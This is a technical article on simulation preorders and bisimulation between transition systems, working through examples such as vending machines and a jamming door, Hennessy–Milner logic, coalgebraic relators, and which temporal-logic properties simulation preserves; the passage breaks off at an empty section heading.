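# Simulation preorders and one-directional refinement between models

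## Transition systems, simulation and the meaning of refinement

In theoretical computer science, a simulation relates two models of a process that moves from state to state when one model can match every step the other takes. The relation has a direction, since a machine that sells tea and coffee can match whatever a tea-only machine does, but the tea-only machine cannot match the sale of a coffee. Ranking models by this relation gives the simulation preorder. Engineers use it to show that a program stays within its specification, and to replace a model too large to search with a smaller one.

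Robin Milner developed the idea of simulation around 1970 while comparing sequential programs. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner (1971) gave a technique for proving that one program simulates another and noted that it resembles Floyd's technique for proving programs correct. Bisimulation, a single relation that is a simulation in both directions, followed a decade later. According to *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025), David Park's 1981 paper was apparently the first to use it in the semantics of programming languages.

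Direction also matters when an agent replaces its world model, which describes the states of its environment and how actions change them. If the agent's goals refer to states of the old model, what still holds after the change depends on which model simulates the other.

### Transition systems and traces

A labelled transition system consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of steps. The step s –a→ s′ means that in state s the system can perform action a and move to state s′. A state may have several outgoing steps with the same action, in which case the model does not specify which one occurs. A state with no outgoing steps is terminal.

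Model checking, the automatic verification of finite models, usually labels the states instead of the steps. In a Kripke structure, the steps have no names, and each state s has a label L(s), typically the set of basic facts that hold in s. Almost everything below applies to both kinds of system with small changes.

Processes can be written in a compact notation instead of drawn as diagrams. The process 0 does nothing, a.P performs a and then behaves as P, and P + Q can behave as P or as Q. A final 0 is usually left out, so a.b is short for a.b.0. Amadio uses this notation for two vending machines, a.(b + c) and a.b + a.c. Here a is inserting a coin, b is taking tea and c is taking coffee. In a.(b + c), the customer can choose either drink after paying. In a.b + a.c, two different a-steps leave the initial state, one leading to a state with only tea and the other to a state with only coffee,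 so the drink is already determined when the coin is inserted.

A trace is the sequence of actions along one run (for a Kripke structure, the sequence of labels). Both vending machines have the same finite traces: the empty one, a, ab and ac.

### The definition of simulation

Let R be a set of pairs of states. R is a simulation when every pair (s, t) in R meets this condition:

> if s –a→ s′, then there is a state t′ with t –a→ t′ and (s′, t′) in R.

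State t simulates state s, written s ⊑ t, when some simulation contains the pair (s, t). For Kripke structures, the simulation condition drops the action name and adds that L(s) = L(t). For whole systems, the definition in lecture slides from RWTH Aachen also requires every initial state of the simulated system to be simulated by an initial state of the other.

To use this condition, one writes down a candidate set of pairs R and checks each pair by looking one step ahead, so the condition is not circular even though it mentions R. Davide Sangiorgi, who wrote a history of bisimulation, regards this proof technique as perhaps the most important contribution of Milner's early papers and attributes its strength to the locality of the checks (quoted in decomposition.al's *where simulation came from*, 2025).

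The set {(a.b, a.(b + c)), (b, b + c), (0, 0)} is a simulation, so a.b ⊑ a.(b + c). The only step from a.b is a, leading to b. The process a.(b + c) matches it by moving to b + c, and the set contains (b, b + c). The only step from b is b, leading to 0, and b + c can do the same. The pair (0, 0) needs no check because 0 has no steps.

Conversely, a.b does not simulate a.(b + c). The step a takes a.(b + c) to b + c, and the only matching step of a.b leads to b. Any simulation relating a.(b + c) to a.b must therefore contain (b + c, b), which is impossible because b cannot match the c step of b + c.

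The relation ⊑ is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive. It is reflexive because the identity relation is a simulation, so s ⊑ s. It is transitive because composing two simulations gives another simulation, since each step of s can be matched by a step of t, which can in turn be matched by a step of u. So s ⊑ t and t ⊑ u imply s ⊑ u. The relation ⊑ is also the largest simulation. It is the union of all simulations, and any union of simulations is a simulation because each pair in the union comes from one of the members, which also contains the successor pair that the condition requires.

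The inverse of a simulation need not be a simulation, as the example of a.b and a.(b + c) shows. The intersection of two simulations need not be one either. In Amadio's counterexample, state 1 has a-steps to 2 and 3, and state x has a-steps to y and z. One simulation pairs 1 with x, 2 with y and 3 with z; another pairs 1 with x, 2 with z and 3 with y. Their intersection contains only (1, x), and it is not a simulation because it has no pairs for the states reached from 1 and x. A largest simulation always exists, but a given pair may have no unique smallest simulation containing it.

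### Computing the relation, and the game behind it

For a finite system, a computer can find ⊑ by starting with the set of all pairs of states and deleting those that violate the condition. Deleting one pair may cause another to violate it, so the procedure repeats until a round deletes nothing. The remaining pairs form a simulation, and no deleted pair belongs to any simulation, so the result is the largest simulation.

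The running example has five distinct states, so there are 25 ordered pairs. The first round deletes every pair (s, t) in which s offers an action that t lacks, leaving 12.

| State s | Candidates for t after round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five states | all five states |
| b | b, b + c | b, b + c |
| b + c | b + c | b + c |
| a.b | a.b, a.(b + c) | a.b, a.(b + c) |
| a.(b + c) | a.b, a.(b + c) | a.(b + c) |

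The first round keeps the pair (a.(b + c), a.b) because both states offer only a. The second round removes it because it depends on the pair (b + c, b), which the first round removed. A third round changes nothing, and 11 pairs remain. The top row shows that every state simulates 0, so a process that does nothing refines every specification, at least under plain simulation.

According to Cairo and Rizzi's *The Complexity of Simulation and Matrix Multiplication* (2018), the classical algorithms for computing simulation take time proportional to m · n on a structure with n states and m steps. Bisimulation takes less time, about m · log n. Deciding whether two states have the same traces is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Cairo and Rizzi also show that any algorithm that computes simulation in time of order n^α could be used to multiply two n × n Boolean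 matrices in time of the same order, which explains why the classical algorithms have been hard to improve.

The same relation can be described as a game between Alice, who challenges, and Bob, who matches. A position is a pair (s, t). If the labels of s and t differ, Alice wins at once. Otherwise she picks a step from s, Bob answers with a step from t, and play continues from the new pair. A player who cannot move loses, and Bob wins if play goes on forever. In a system with named actions, Bob must also copy the action that Alice chose. State t simulates s exactly when Alice has no winning strategy from (s, t). If a simulation contains (s, t), Bob can use it to answer every move. Conversely, the positions from which Bob can always avoid losing form a simulation.

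From (a.(b + c), a.b), Alice plays a, Bob has to move to b, and Alice plays c, which Bob cannot match. She wins in two moves, and the deletion procedure removed this pair in its second round. In general, the procedure removes a pair by round k exactly when Alice can force a win within k moves. Alice must always play on the left-hand side. The bisimulation game lets her switch sides between rounds, which makes Bob's task harder.

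### From simulation to traces

If s ⊑ t, then every finite trace of s is also a trace of t. By definition, t can match the first step of any run of s, and the states reached are again related, so the same argument applies to each later step. Simulation is therefore a sufficient test for trace inclusion, and checking it takes much less computation than comparing the sets of traces directly.

Trace inclusion does not imply simulation. The two vending machines have identical traces, and a.b + a.c ⊑ a.(b + c) holds because b + c can match both b and c. The reverse fails. Alice inserts the coin and reaches b + c, and Bob must match her with an a-step to either b or c before he knows which drink she will order. She then orders the one he can no longer supply. Traces miss this difference because they record which sequences can occur, but not when alternatives are ruled out.

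What simulation can distinguish depends on the labels. The slides from RWTH Aachen model a similar pair of machines as Kripke structures. When coke and soda have separate labels, only one machine simulates the other. If both drinks are labelled "drink", the same two machines simulate each other.

Some authors count only complete traces, which come from runs that either continue forever or end in a terminal state. Simulation does not guarantee inclusion of these traces. RWTH Aachen gives the example of a system that takes one step and halts, and another that loops forever, with the same label on every state. The looping system simulates the halting one but lacks its complete trace of length two. Inclusion of complete traces does follow when the simulated system has no terminal states.

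### Which way the order points

Authors disagree about which way round to write the preorder. *Unique Solutions of Guarded Recursive Equations* (van Glabbeek, 2025) illustrates the choice with the processes a and a + b, which could be ordered as a ⊑ a + b or as a + b ⊑ a. The case for a ⊑ a + b is that a + b can mimic a, and that a has fewer runs. Tony Hoare, however, argues that P ⊑ Q ought to mean that Q improves on P, in the sense that all good properties of P also hold for Q. This puts the specification on the left and the implementation on the right.

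Under Hoare's principle, whether a improves on a + b depends on which properties count as good. If they are safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens), they are claims about all runs. Removing runs can make such claims true but never false, so a improves on a + b. But a specification may also require that certain behaviours remain possible. Adding runs cannot violate that kind of requirement, so a + b then improves on a.

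Van Glabbeek therefore separates two readings. In the "may" order, P is below Q when behaviour possible for P is also possible for Q, so a is below a + b. In the "must" order, P is below Q when behaviour required of P is also required of Q, so a + b is below a. If neither process diverges or leaves part of its behaviour unspecified, P is below Q in the may order exactly when Q is below P in the must order, so a reader who mistakes one convention for the other will get every preservation result backwards.

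The subject and object of "simulates" have switched since 1970. In Milner's handwritten memo of that year, available at decomposition.al, a "real" program with an efficient but awkward data representation simulates the "ideal" program the programmer had in mind. Milner concludes that if the ideal program is totally correct, so is the real one. In the slides from RWTH Aachen, the abstract system instead simulates the concrete one.

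From here on, s ⊑ t means that t simulates s, in line with the may order. An implementation goes on the left of its specification, and s refines t when t allows everything that s does.

### Two senses of "refine"

Refining a model ordinarily means adding detail, such as splitting the state "in the house" into "in the kitchen" and "in the hall", but in verification it means removing behaviours. A model can be refined in either sense without being refined in the other. For example, the process a.b has fewer behaviours than a.(b + c), but its states are no more detailed.

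The slides from RWTH Aachen give a condition under which the two senses agree. Let T be the detailed system, and let f map each detailed state to a coarse one, so that states mapped to the same coarse state have the same label. The coarse system T_f has a step f(s) → f(s′) for every detailed step s → s′. Coarse states inherit their labels, and the images of initial states are initial. The set of all pairs (s, f(s)) is then a simulation, because the coarse step f(s) → f(s′) matches the detailed step s → s′. Hence T ⊑ T_f, and the more detailed system is also the one with fewer behaviours. This still holds if the coarse system has additional steps.

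The slides apply this to a short program with two natural numbers, x and y. While x is greater than zero, the program subtracts one from x and adds one to y. It then returns 111 if y is even and 000 if y is odd. The abstraction keeps only whether x is zero and whether y is even. Subtracting one from a positive x now has two possible outcomes, "still positive" or "zero", because the abstract state no longer records the value of x. If x = 2 and y = 0 at the start, the original program runs the loop twice and returns 111. The abstract version can do the same, but its smaller state space also allows it to leave the loop after one round and return 000, or to stay in the loop forever.

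The function f must satisfy the condition on steps to give a simulation. For example, a floor plan might have two states, east wing and west wing, with no passage between them. A surveyor then divides each wing into rooms and finds a door between the wings. Every room still belongs to one wing, so f exists, but the step through the door has no counterpart on the plan. No other relation could make the plan simulate the survey either, because simulation implies trace inclusion and the survey has the trace "east, west", which the plan lacks.

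## Why mutual simulation falls short of bisimulation

Two processes can simulate each other and still behave differently. Mutual simulation requires s ⊑ t and t ⊑ s, but the two directions may rest on different relations. Bisimulation requires one relation that works both ways. A simulation R is a bisimulation when every pair (s, t) in R also meets the reverse condition:

> if t –a→ t′, then there is a state s′ with s –a→ s′ and (s′, t′) in R.

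States s and t are bisimilar, written s ~ t, when some bisimulation contains the pair (s, t). The reverse condition means that the converse of R (R with every pair reversed) is also a simulation. Some authors instead define a bisimulation as a symmetric simulation. This does not change which states are bisimilar because, as Amadio points out, the union of a bisimulation and its converse is a symmetric bisimulation.

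Bisimilar states always simulate each other, because a bisimulation R and its converse are both simulations. The reverse implication fails, as a very small example shows.

### A door that sometimes jams

Let P = a.b and Q = a.b + a, where a is pushing a door and b is walking through it. In P, the door always opens when someone pushes it. In Q, a push can lead either to b, where the door is open, or to 0, where it has jammed. These two relations show that P and Q simulate each other:

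> R₁ = {(P, Q), (b, b), (0, 0)}
>
> R₂ = {(Q, P), (b, b), (0, b), (0, 0)}

R₁ establishes P ⊑ Q because Q can match P's a-step by moving to its own state b. R₂ establishes Q ⊑ P because P can match both of Q's a-steps with its only a-step, which leads to b. When Q steps to 0, the resulting pair is (0, b), and P has nothing more to match because Q has no steps from 0.

Neither relation is the converse of the other. The converse of R₂ contains (b, 0), which R₁ lacks. No simulation can contain this pair, because 0 cannot match b. It follows that no bisimulation contains (P, Q), since it would have to match Q's a-step to 0 with P's only a-step, which leads to b, and so would have to contain (b, 0).

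In the bisimulation game, Alice may switch sides between rounds, and the same argument takes two rounds. From (P, Q), Alice first moves on the right, from Q to 0. Bob has to answer with P's step to b. Alice then switches to the left and plays b, which Bob cannot match from 0. If she had to stay on one side throughout, she would lose whichever side she picked.

P and Q also have the same finite traces: the empty one, a and ab. Their complete traces differ, because a run of Q can end after a. If an agent's old world model described the door as P and its new one describes it as Q, checking for simulation in both directions would reveal no problem, even though a plan that depends on getting through after one push is reliable only under P.

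A counterexample needs at least two steps in sequence. If two processes that simulate each other can each take at most one step, they offer the same actions and every step ends in 0, so they are bisimilar. The two steps can use the same action. For example, a.a and a.a + a simulate each other but are not bisimilar, for the same reason as P and Q.

### Outcomes that better outcomes hide

Simulation does not detect the jam because every state simulates 0, and so 0 ⊑ b. Kučera and Mayr use the same pattern in *Why is Simulation Harder Than Bisimulation?* to turn questions about simulation into questions about mutual simulation. For any s and t, they compare two processes, written here as a.s + a.t, which has a-steps to both s and t, and a.t, which has an a-step to t alone. These processes simulate each other exactly when s ⊑ t. The door is the case in which s is 0 and t is b.

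If s ⊑ t, the processes a.s + a.t and a.t simulate each other, but they are bisimilar only if s ~ t. Every pair with s ⊑ t but not t ⊑ s therefore yields another counterexample. For example, let s = b and t = b + c, where b stands for tea and c for coffee. The first process is then a vending machine that sometimes has no coffee, and the second is one that always has both drinks. These counterexamples rely on a state with two a-steps. In deterministic systems, which have no such states, mutual simulation implies bisimilarity.

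Kučera and Mayr also report that for any finitely branching system, in which each state has finitely many steps, there is a second system with the same states where two states are bisimilar exactly when they simulate each other in the first. One way to build the second system is to delete a step whenever another step from the same state, with the same action, leads to a state that simulates the first step's target but is not simulated by it. In the door example, this deletes the jam and turns Q into P. Mutual simulation thus ignores dominated outcomes, meaning those that offer fewer possibilities than an alternative with the same action. Offering fewer possibilities is often what makes an outcome bad.

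A simulation game can still capture bisimulation if the systems have extra actions. Kučera and Mayr construct enlarged states s′ and t′ such that s ~ t exactly when s′ ⊑ t′. Alice moves only on the left, but s′ has a loop for each step that t might take. To attack with a step on the right, she plays the corresponding loop. Bob answers by moving to a new state that records which left-hand step he would use as a match. In the next round, Alice takes that left-hand step under a new name, and Bob has to take the right-hand step she chose. If she tries anything else, Bob moves to a state that simulates everything. In the door example, Alice plays the loop for the jam, and Bob can only record the step to b. The second round ends at the enlarged versions of b and 0, where Alice wins by playing b.

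This construction takes polynomial time for many kinds of system, including pushdown automata, whose memory is a stack. Kučera and Mayr offer it as an explanation of why simulation is usually harder to compute than bisimulation. A method that decides simulation for such systems can also be used to decide bisimulation, but existing results suggest that there is no efficient general reduction from simulation to bisimulation.

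### Hennessy–Milner logic and the place of negation

Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner devised a logic whose formulas describe what a process can do. The formula true holds at every state, φ ∧ ψ holds where both φ and ψ hold, and ¬φ holds where φ fails. The formula ⟨a⟩φ holds at a state if at least one a-step from it leads to a state where φ holds. The formula [a]φ, short for ¬⟨a⟩¬φ, holds at a state if every a-step from it leads to a state where φ holds.

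| Formula | Meaning for the door | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩true | Some push opens the door | true | true |
| ¬⟨b⟩true | Nobody can walk through before pushing | true | true |
| ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩true | Some push jams the door | false | true |
| [a]⟨b⟩true | Every push opens the door | true | false |

A formula is positive if it uses only true, ∧ and ⟨a⟩. For finitely branching systems, the logic characterises both relations:

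- s ⊑ t exactly when every positive formula that holds of s also holds of t.
- s ~ t exactly when s and t satisfy the same formulas, including those with negation.

If s ⊑ t, positive formulas carry over from s to t, by induction on the length of the formula. Suppose ⟨a⟩φ holds of s. Then s has an a-step to some s′ where φ holds, and t can match it with an a-step to some t′ that simulates s′. Since φ is a shorter positive formula, it carries over from s′ to t′, so ⟨a⟩φ holds of t.

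For the converse, suppose that t satisfies every positive formula that s satisfies, and that s –a→ s′. Then some a-successor of t satisfies every positive formula that s′ satisfies. Otherwise each a-successor tᵢ of t would fail some positive formula φᵢ that holds of s′. The formula ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) would then hold of s but not of t, contrary to the assumption. So t can match every step of s, and the relation between s and t is a simulation.

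The second half of the proof needs finite branching, because a formula can conjoin only finitely many φᵢ. Let t be a process whose first a-step fixes how many more a-steps it will take, which can be any finite number. Let s have the same options plus one that continues forever. Each positive formula describes only finitely many steps, so any that holds of s also holds of t. But t does not simulate s, because if s takes the endless option, t must commit to a finite number of steps and will eventually stop while s continues.

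Negation reverses the direction in which a formula carries over. If s ⊑ t and φ is positive, φ carries over from s to t and ¬φ from t to s. Processes that simulate each other therefore agree on all positive formulas and their negations. They can disagree only when a negation occurs inside ⟨a⟩, as in ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩true. After Q jams and P answers, Q is in state 0 and P is in state b. These states are related only by 0 ⊑ b, but carrying ¬⟨b⟩true from 0 to b would require b ⊑ 0. Q therefore satisfies ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩true and P does not. The formula also describes how Alice wins the game. She plays a on Q, switches to P at the negation and then plays b.

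It is less clear that an observer could ever establish [a]⟨b⟩true by experiment. Someone who has seen the door open a hundred times has not ruled out that it can jam. Milner assumed that the weather determines which step the system takes, that there are finitely many kinds of weather, and that the experimenter controls them, so one push in each kind is enough. Another approach assumes that every step has some minimum probability, so repeated trials can make the experimenter as confident as desired. But both assumptions let the experimenter detect more than bisimulation does, because the experimenter also learns which step goes with which weather in the first case, and how likely each step is relative to the others in the second.

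### Nested simulation

A series of relations between mutual simulation and bisimulation allows Alice a limited number of switches. In *Similarity Quotients as Final Coalgebras*, Levy describes a 2-nested simulation as a simulation R contained in the converse of similarity, which means that t ⊑ s for every pair (s, t) in R. We write s ⊑₂ t when some 2-nested simulation contains (s, t).

Mutual simulation requires the reverse simulation only at the starting pair, whereas 2-nested simulation requires it at every matched pair. For the door this makes a difference in one direction:

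- P ⊑₂ Q holds. R₁ is a simulation, and its pairs also satisfy the reverse requirement, since Q ⊑ P, b ⊑ b and 0 ⊑ 0.
- Q ⊑₂ P fails. P must still answer the jam by moving to b, which produces the pair (0, b), but b ⊑ 0 is false.

Ready simulation also detects the jam because it compares the actions available in matched states, and b is available in only one of the two.

Repeating the definition gives deeper levels. A 3-nested simulation is a simulation in which t ⊑₂ s holds for every pair (s, t), and so on. Suppose a step c leads down a corridor to a door. The process c.Q always leads to the door that may jam, Q, while c.Q + c.P may lead to either Q or the reliable door, P. These processes are 2-nested similar in both directions. When c.Q + c.P moves to P, c.Q matches this by moving to Q, and the pair (P, Q) is acceptable because P ⊑₂ Q. The third level also requires Q ⊑₂ P, which fails.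 The formula ⟨c⟩[a]⟨b⟩true holds when some corridor leads to a reliable door, so it is true of c.Q + c.P but not of c.Q. Adding more corridors in the same way gives a pair that first differs at any chosen level.

In the game for n-nested simulation, Alice starts on the left and may switch sides at most n − 1 times. In the logic, each level allows one more layer of negation. Every formula has finitely many layers, so two states that are related at every level satisfy the same formulas. In a finitely branching system, such states are bisimilar.

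The second level has a separate justification. Suppose an observer can place a process inside larger programs, built from a broad class of operators, and can see only the complete traces of the result. This observer can tell two processes apart exactly when they are not 2-nested similar in both directions.

### Two-way similarity in coalgebra

The theory of coalgebras treats many kinds of transition system together. A coalgebra consists of a set X of states and a function that maps each state to its one-step behaviour, an element of a set F(X). F determines the kind of system. For systems without action names, F(X) contains all sets of states, and the function maps each state to its set of successors. For probabilistic systems, F(X) contains probability distributions over states.

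Each notion of simulation comes from a relator, a rule for extending a relation R between states to one-step behaviours. For ordinary simulation, the rule relates a set u to a set v when every x in u has a partner y in v with (x, y) in R. For bisimulation, every y in v must also have a partner in u.

In *Simulations in coalgebra*, Hughes and Jacobs (2005) obtain rules for simulation from an order on one-step behaviours, such as inclusion between sets of successors. They call similarity in both directions "two-way similarity" and distinguish it from bisimilarity, but also give a condition under which the two coincide.

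Levy's treatment of relators shows where the difference arises. Bisimilarity is the largest relation in which every matched pair satisfies both the simulation rule and its reverse. Mutual similarity is the result of first computing similarity in each direction and then keeping only the pairs related both ways. It is coarser because similarity in one direction may depend on matches that fail in the other, such as (0, b) in R₂.

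Levy argues that someone interested only in similarity should treat states that simulate each other as equal. Levy constructs a universe of processes in which they are equal by replacing sets of successors with lower sets, which contain everything that any of their members simulates. P has one a-successor, b, and Q has two, b and 0. Since b simulates 0, both sets generate the same lower set, and P and Q become the same element. Deleting dominated steps also removes the difference, but it does so by removing Q's a-step to 0, whereas Levy's construction in effect adds that step to P.

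Goncharov, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) ask in *Relators and Notions of Simulation Revisited* when a notion of simulation is a reliable test for behavioural equivalence. Two states are behaviourally equivalent if behaviour-preserving maps can send them to the same state of some third system. For labelled transition systems, this amounts to bisimilarity. A notion of simulation is sound if it relates only behaviourally equivalent states, and complete if it relates every pair of behaviourally equivalent states. Ordinary simulation is complete but not sound, since P ⊑ Q holds even though P and Q are not behaviourally equivalent.

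They find that soundness essentially requires the relator to turn equality between states into equality between one-step behaviours. The relator for ordinary simulation turns equality into inclusion, so it relates {b} to {b, 0}. The relator for bisimulation has the required property. This property is also sufficient for soundness if the relator meets some standard conditions on how it treats functions and composed relations.

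A relation can be sound even if it matches steps quite differently from an ordinary bisimulation. For systems with two actions a and b, Goncharov and colleagues define a "twisted bisimulation", in which a related pair may match a-steps with b-steps, b-steps with a-steps, and b-steps with b-steps, provided that each kind of match works in both directions. States related in this way are still bisimilar in the ordinary sense.

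### What the 1994 title means

*Bisimulation is Two-Way Simulation* (Bergstra and Stefanescu, 1994) proves that bisimulation is the equivalence relation generated by simulations via functions. Despite the title, this does not contradict the distinction between mutual simulation and bisimulation, because these functions must reflect steps as well as preserve them. A function f from the states of one system to those of another preserves steps if s –a→ s′ implies f(s) –a→ f(s′). It reflects them if any step f(s) –a→ t′ comes from a step s –a→ s′ with f(s′) = t′. Without the second condition the theorem would be false, because one could map every state of every system to a single state with a loop for each action, which would make all processes equivalent.

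The graph of each such function is already a simulation in both directions, so it is a bisimulation. For instance, such a function can merge two copies of the state b without changing what the system can do. The equivalence generated by these functions relates two systems when a chain of the functions, each followed forwards or backwards, connects them.

*Full abstraction for fair testing in CCS (expanded version)* (2014) gives a related characterisation that shows how a bisimulation supplies the functions. Any relation R can be treated as a transition system whose states are the pairs in R, where (s, t) has an a-step to (s′, t′) when s –a→ s′ and t –a→ t′. One function maps each pair to its first component, and another maps it to its second. R is a simulation exactly when the first function reflects steps, and a bisimulation exactly when both do. For R₁, the first function reflects the steps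 of P, but the second does not reflect Q's step to 0, because R₁ has no pair (b, 0). According to *Relating Coalgebraic Notions of Bisimulation*, some authors define two coalgebras as bisimilar when a third has behaviour-preserving functions onto both.

*Bisimulations for fuzzy automata* (2011), which deals with automata whose steps are possible to a degree, uses "two-way simulation" in the weaker sense, for a pair of simulations that need not be inverse to each other. Bisimulation is a more restrictive concept there. P and Q are two-way similar in this weaker sense, but not in the sense of the 1994 title.

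## Which temporal properties simulation preserves

A Hennessy–Milner formula can describe only a fixed number of steps, so no single formula can express that a system never reaches a hazard. Temporal logic adds operators that range over whole runs. When s ⊑ t, a property about all runs that holds at t also holds at s, and a property about some run that holds at s also holds at t. Properties that mix the two may not be preserved in either direction. The results below concern Kripke structures, in which related states must have the same label.

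### Temporal operators and path quantifiers

A path is a run from a given state. For now, assume that every state has at least one outgoing step, so that paths can always continue forever. Four operators describe a path:

- Xφ ("next"): φ holds from the second state onwards.
- Fφ ("eventually"): φ holds at some point.
- Gφ ("always"): φ holds at every point.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every point before it.

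The path quantifiers A and E turn descriptions of paths into properties of states. Aφ holds at a state if every path from it satisfies φ, and Eφ holds if at least one does. So AG ¬hazard means no run ever reaches a hazard, EF goal means some run reaches the goal, and AF goal means every run reaches it.

CTL* combines these operators freely with negation, "and" and "or". Its fragment CTL requires a path quantifier directly before every temporal operator. Linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas contain no path quantifiers, and a state satisfies an LTL formula φ when it satisfies Aφ.

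ACTL*, the universal part of CTL*, has the quantifier A but not E, and allows negation only in front of atomic labels such as "goal". Without this limit on negation, E could still be expressed, since ¬A¬φ means the same as Eφ. The limit also rules out the usual definition of "always" as "not eventually not". Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, therefore add the operator "releases". The formula "φ releases ψ" means that ψ holds up to and including the first point where φ holds, or forever if φ never does. "Always ψ", written Gψ, can then be defined as "false releases ψ".

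ECTL* is the existential counterpart of ACTL*, with E in place of A. Negating an ACTL* formula and pushing the negation inwards gives an ECTL* formula. For example, the negation of AG ¬hazard is EF hazard.

ACTL* can express more than LTL because it allows one A inside another. Consider a lamp that starts on, may go off once at any time, and then comes back on permanently. Every run of the lamp satisfies FG on, so AFG on holds. But AF AG on fails, because on the run where the lamp never goes off, it could still go off at every point. According to Grumberg and Long, no LTL formula is equivalent to AF AG p. Likewise, no formula of ACTL, the universal part of CTL, is equivalent to AFG p.

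### The preservation theorem

Suppose that s ⊑ t, that related states have the same labels, and that every state has an outgoing step. Then every ACTL* formula that holds at t also holds at s, and every ECTL* formula that holds at s also holds at t.

Grumberg and Long prove the first half for a version of simulation that includes fairness. Without fairness, the proof starts from the fact that for every path s₀ s₁ s₂ … from s, there is a path t₀ t₁ t₂ … from t with sᵢ ⊑ tᵢ for every i. This path exists because t can match the steps one after another. We call two such paths matched.

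Induction on the structure of formulas proves two claims together. If s ⊑ t, every ACTL* state formula that holds at t also holds at s. Every path formula that holds on the path of t also holds on the matched path of s.

- *Labels.* Related states have the same label, so they agree on every atomic formula and its negation.
- *"And" and "or".* If both parts pass from t to s, or from one path to the other, so do their conjunction and disjunction.
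- *Aφ.* Suppose Aφ holds at t, and take any path from s. It has a matched path from t, which satisfies φ because all paths from t do. By the induction hypothesis, the path from s satisfies φ too. Since the choice of path was arbitrary, Aφ holds at s.
- *State formulas on a path.* A path satisfies a state formula when its first state does, and the first states of matched paths are related.
- *Temporal operators.* Removing the first n states from two matched paths leaves two matched paths. If the path from t satisfies φ U ψ because ψ holds from position n and φ holds at all earlier positions, the same n works for the path from s. The arguments for "next" and "releases" are similar.

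The proof has no case for Eφ. If Eφ holds at t, some path from t satisfies φ, but s may have no path that matches it.

The second half follows by negation. Suppose an ECTL* formula held at s but not at t. Its negation is equivalent to an ACTL* formula, which would hold at t and therefore at s, a contradiction.

For finite systems without dead ends, the slides from RWTH Aachen also give the converse: if every ACTL formula that holds at t holds at s, then s ⊑ t. It is enough to check the formulas without "until". The vending machines show why trace inclusion would be too weak. Label their states "paid", "tea" and "coffee", and let the final states loop. The formula AX(AX tea ∨ AX coffee) then means that the drink is settled as soon as the customer has paid. It holds for a.b + a.c, where inserting the coin determines the drink, but not for a.(b + c). The two machines have the same traces and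 so satisfy the same LTL formulas. In *Fair simulation*, Henzinger, Kupferman and Rajamani (2002) describe simulation as the coarsest abstraction that preserves universal branching-time properties.

### Dead ends and vacuous refinement

The theorem can fail when a run stops. Let s be an unlabelled state with no steps, and let t be an unlabelled state whose only step leads to a looping goal state. Then s ⊑ t, because s has no steps for t to match. If stopped runs count as complete, AF goal holds at t but fails at s, whose only run ends without reaching the goal. The existential half also fails, since EG ¬goal holds at s but not at t.

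The proof fails at the case for Aφ. The run of s is complete, but the matching run of t is the beginning of a longer one, and AF goal applies only to complete runs. s still satisfies AG ¬hazard whenever t does, because if a run of s reached a hazard, t could match it up to that point and reach a hazard too.

Grumberg and Long define paths as infinite, so A quantifies only over runs that never stop. This keeps the theorem true but changes what the formulas mean. A dead end has no infinite path, so every formula that begins with A holds there, including AF goal and AX false.

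Plain simulation checks that an implementation does nothing forbidden, but it doesn't require the implementation to do anything. When processes are compared only by their named actions, not by state labels, every process simulates 0, the process that takes no actions, so an unplugged vending machine refines the specification of a working one.

One remedy is to add a loop to every dead end, so that a halted system stays in the same state forever. In the first example, s can then loop on its unlabelled state, but t must move to the goal, so s ⊑ t no longer holds. In the action-labelled setting, the loop can have a special action such as "halted", which only halted states can match. Another remedy is to use a stronger relation such as ready simulation, which also compares the available actions. Van Glabbeek and Ploeger report in *Correcting a Space-Efficient Simulation Algorithm* that ready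 simulation is widely considered appropriate where deadlock matters.

### The trap

Even without dead ends, the theorem does not cover formulas that place E inside A or A inside E. In a system S with three states, s₀ leads to s₁, which can loop or move to a goal state g, and g loops forever. Only g has a label. System T has corresponding states t₀, t₁ and g′ with the same steps, plus an unlabelled state d. T can also step from t₀ to d, and the only step from d is a loop.

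The two systems simulate each other:

The relation {(s₀, t₀), (s₁, t₁), (g, g′)} shows that S ⊑ T, and the relation {(t₀, s₀), (t₁, s₁), (g′, g), (d, s₁)} shows that T ⊑ S.

The last pair matters most. When T enters the trap, S moves to s₁ and matches each further step by looping there. S could leave s₁ for the goal at any time, but simulation in this direction does not require T to be able to do the same.

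| Formula | Meaning | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF goal | Some run reaches the goal | true | true |
| AF goal | Every run reaches the goal | false | false |
| AG(¬goal ∨ AG goal) | No run leaves the goal after reaching it | true | true |
| AG EF goal | From everywhere the goal can still be reached | true | false |
| EX AG ¬goal | Some first step puts the goal out of reach | false | true |

The first three formulas belong to ACTL* or ECTL*, so by the theorem S and T agree on them. The last two combine both quantifiers. AG EF goal holds in S because g is reachable from all three states, but fails in T because g is not reachable from d.

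The property AG EF goal holds in S and fails in T, even though each simulates the other. Simulation therefore preserves it in neither direction. Since S and T agree on every ACTL* and ECTL* formula, neither logic can express the property. Grumberg and Long note that ACTL* cannot express it and describe it as a weak form of absence of deadlock.

Bisimulation does preserve the property, because bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL* formulas. The states s₀ and t₀ are not bisimilar, as the bisimulation game shows. Alice moves from t₀ to d, and Bob has to move from s₀ to s₁. Alice then switches sides and moves from s₁ to the goal, which Bob cannot match from d.

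The trap also limits how far one can shrink a system by merging states that simulate each other. The usual construction gives a merged state every step that any of its members has. According to RWTH Aachen, the merged system and the original simulate each other. They therefore satisfy the same ACTL* and ECTL* formulas if there are no dead ends. But suppose S and T are parts of one larger system. Merging s₀ and t₀ gives a state with a step to the trap, so AG EF goal, which was true at s₀, is false at the merged state.

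*Computing Reachable Simulations* (Ganty, Manini and Ranzato, 2022) describes the merged system as precise enough for LTL and for branching formulas "without quantifier switches". Where those formulas suffice, merging states by simulation reduces the state space more than merging them by bisimulation. In some models that combine discrete control with continuous quantities, such as two-dimensional rectangular automata, bisimulation can leave infinitely many merged states, while simulation always leaves finitely many.

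### Checking a smaller model

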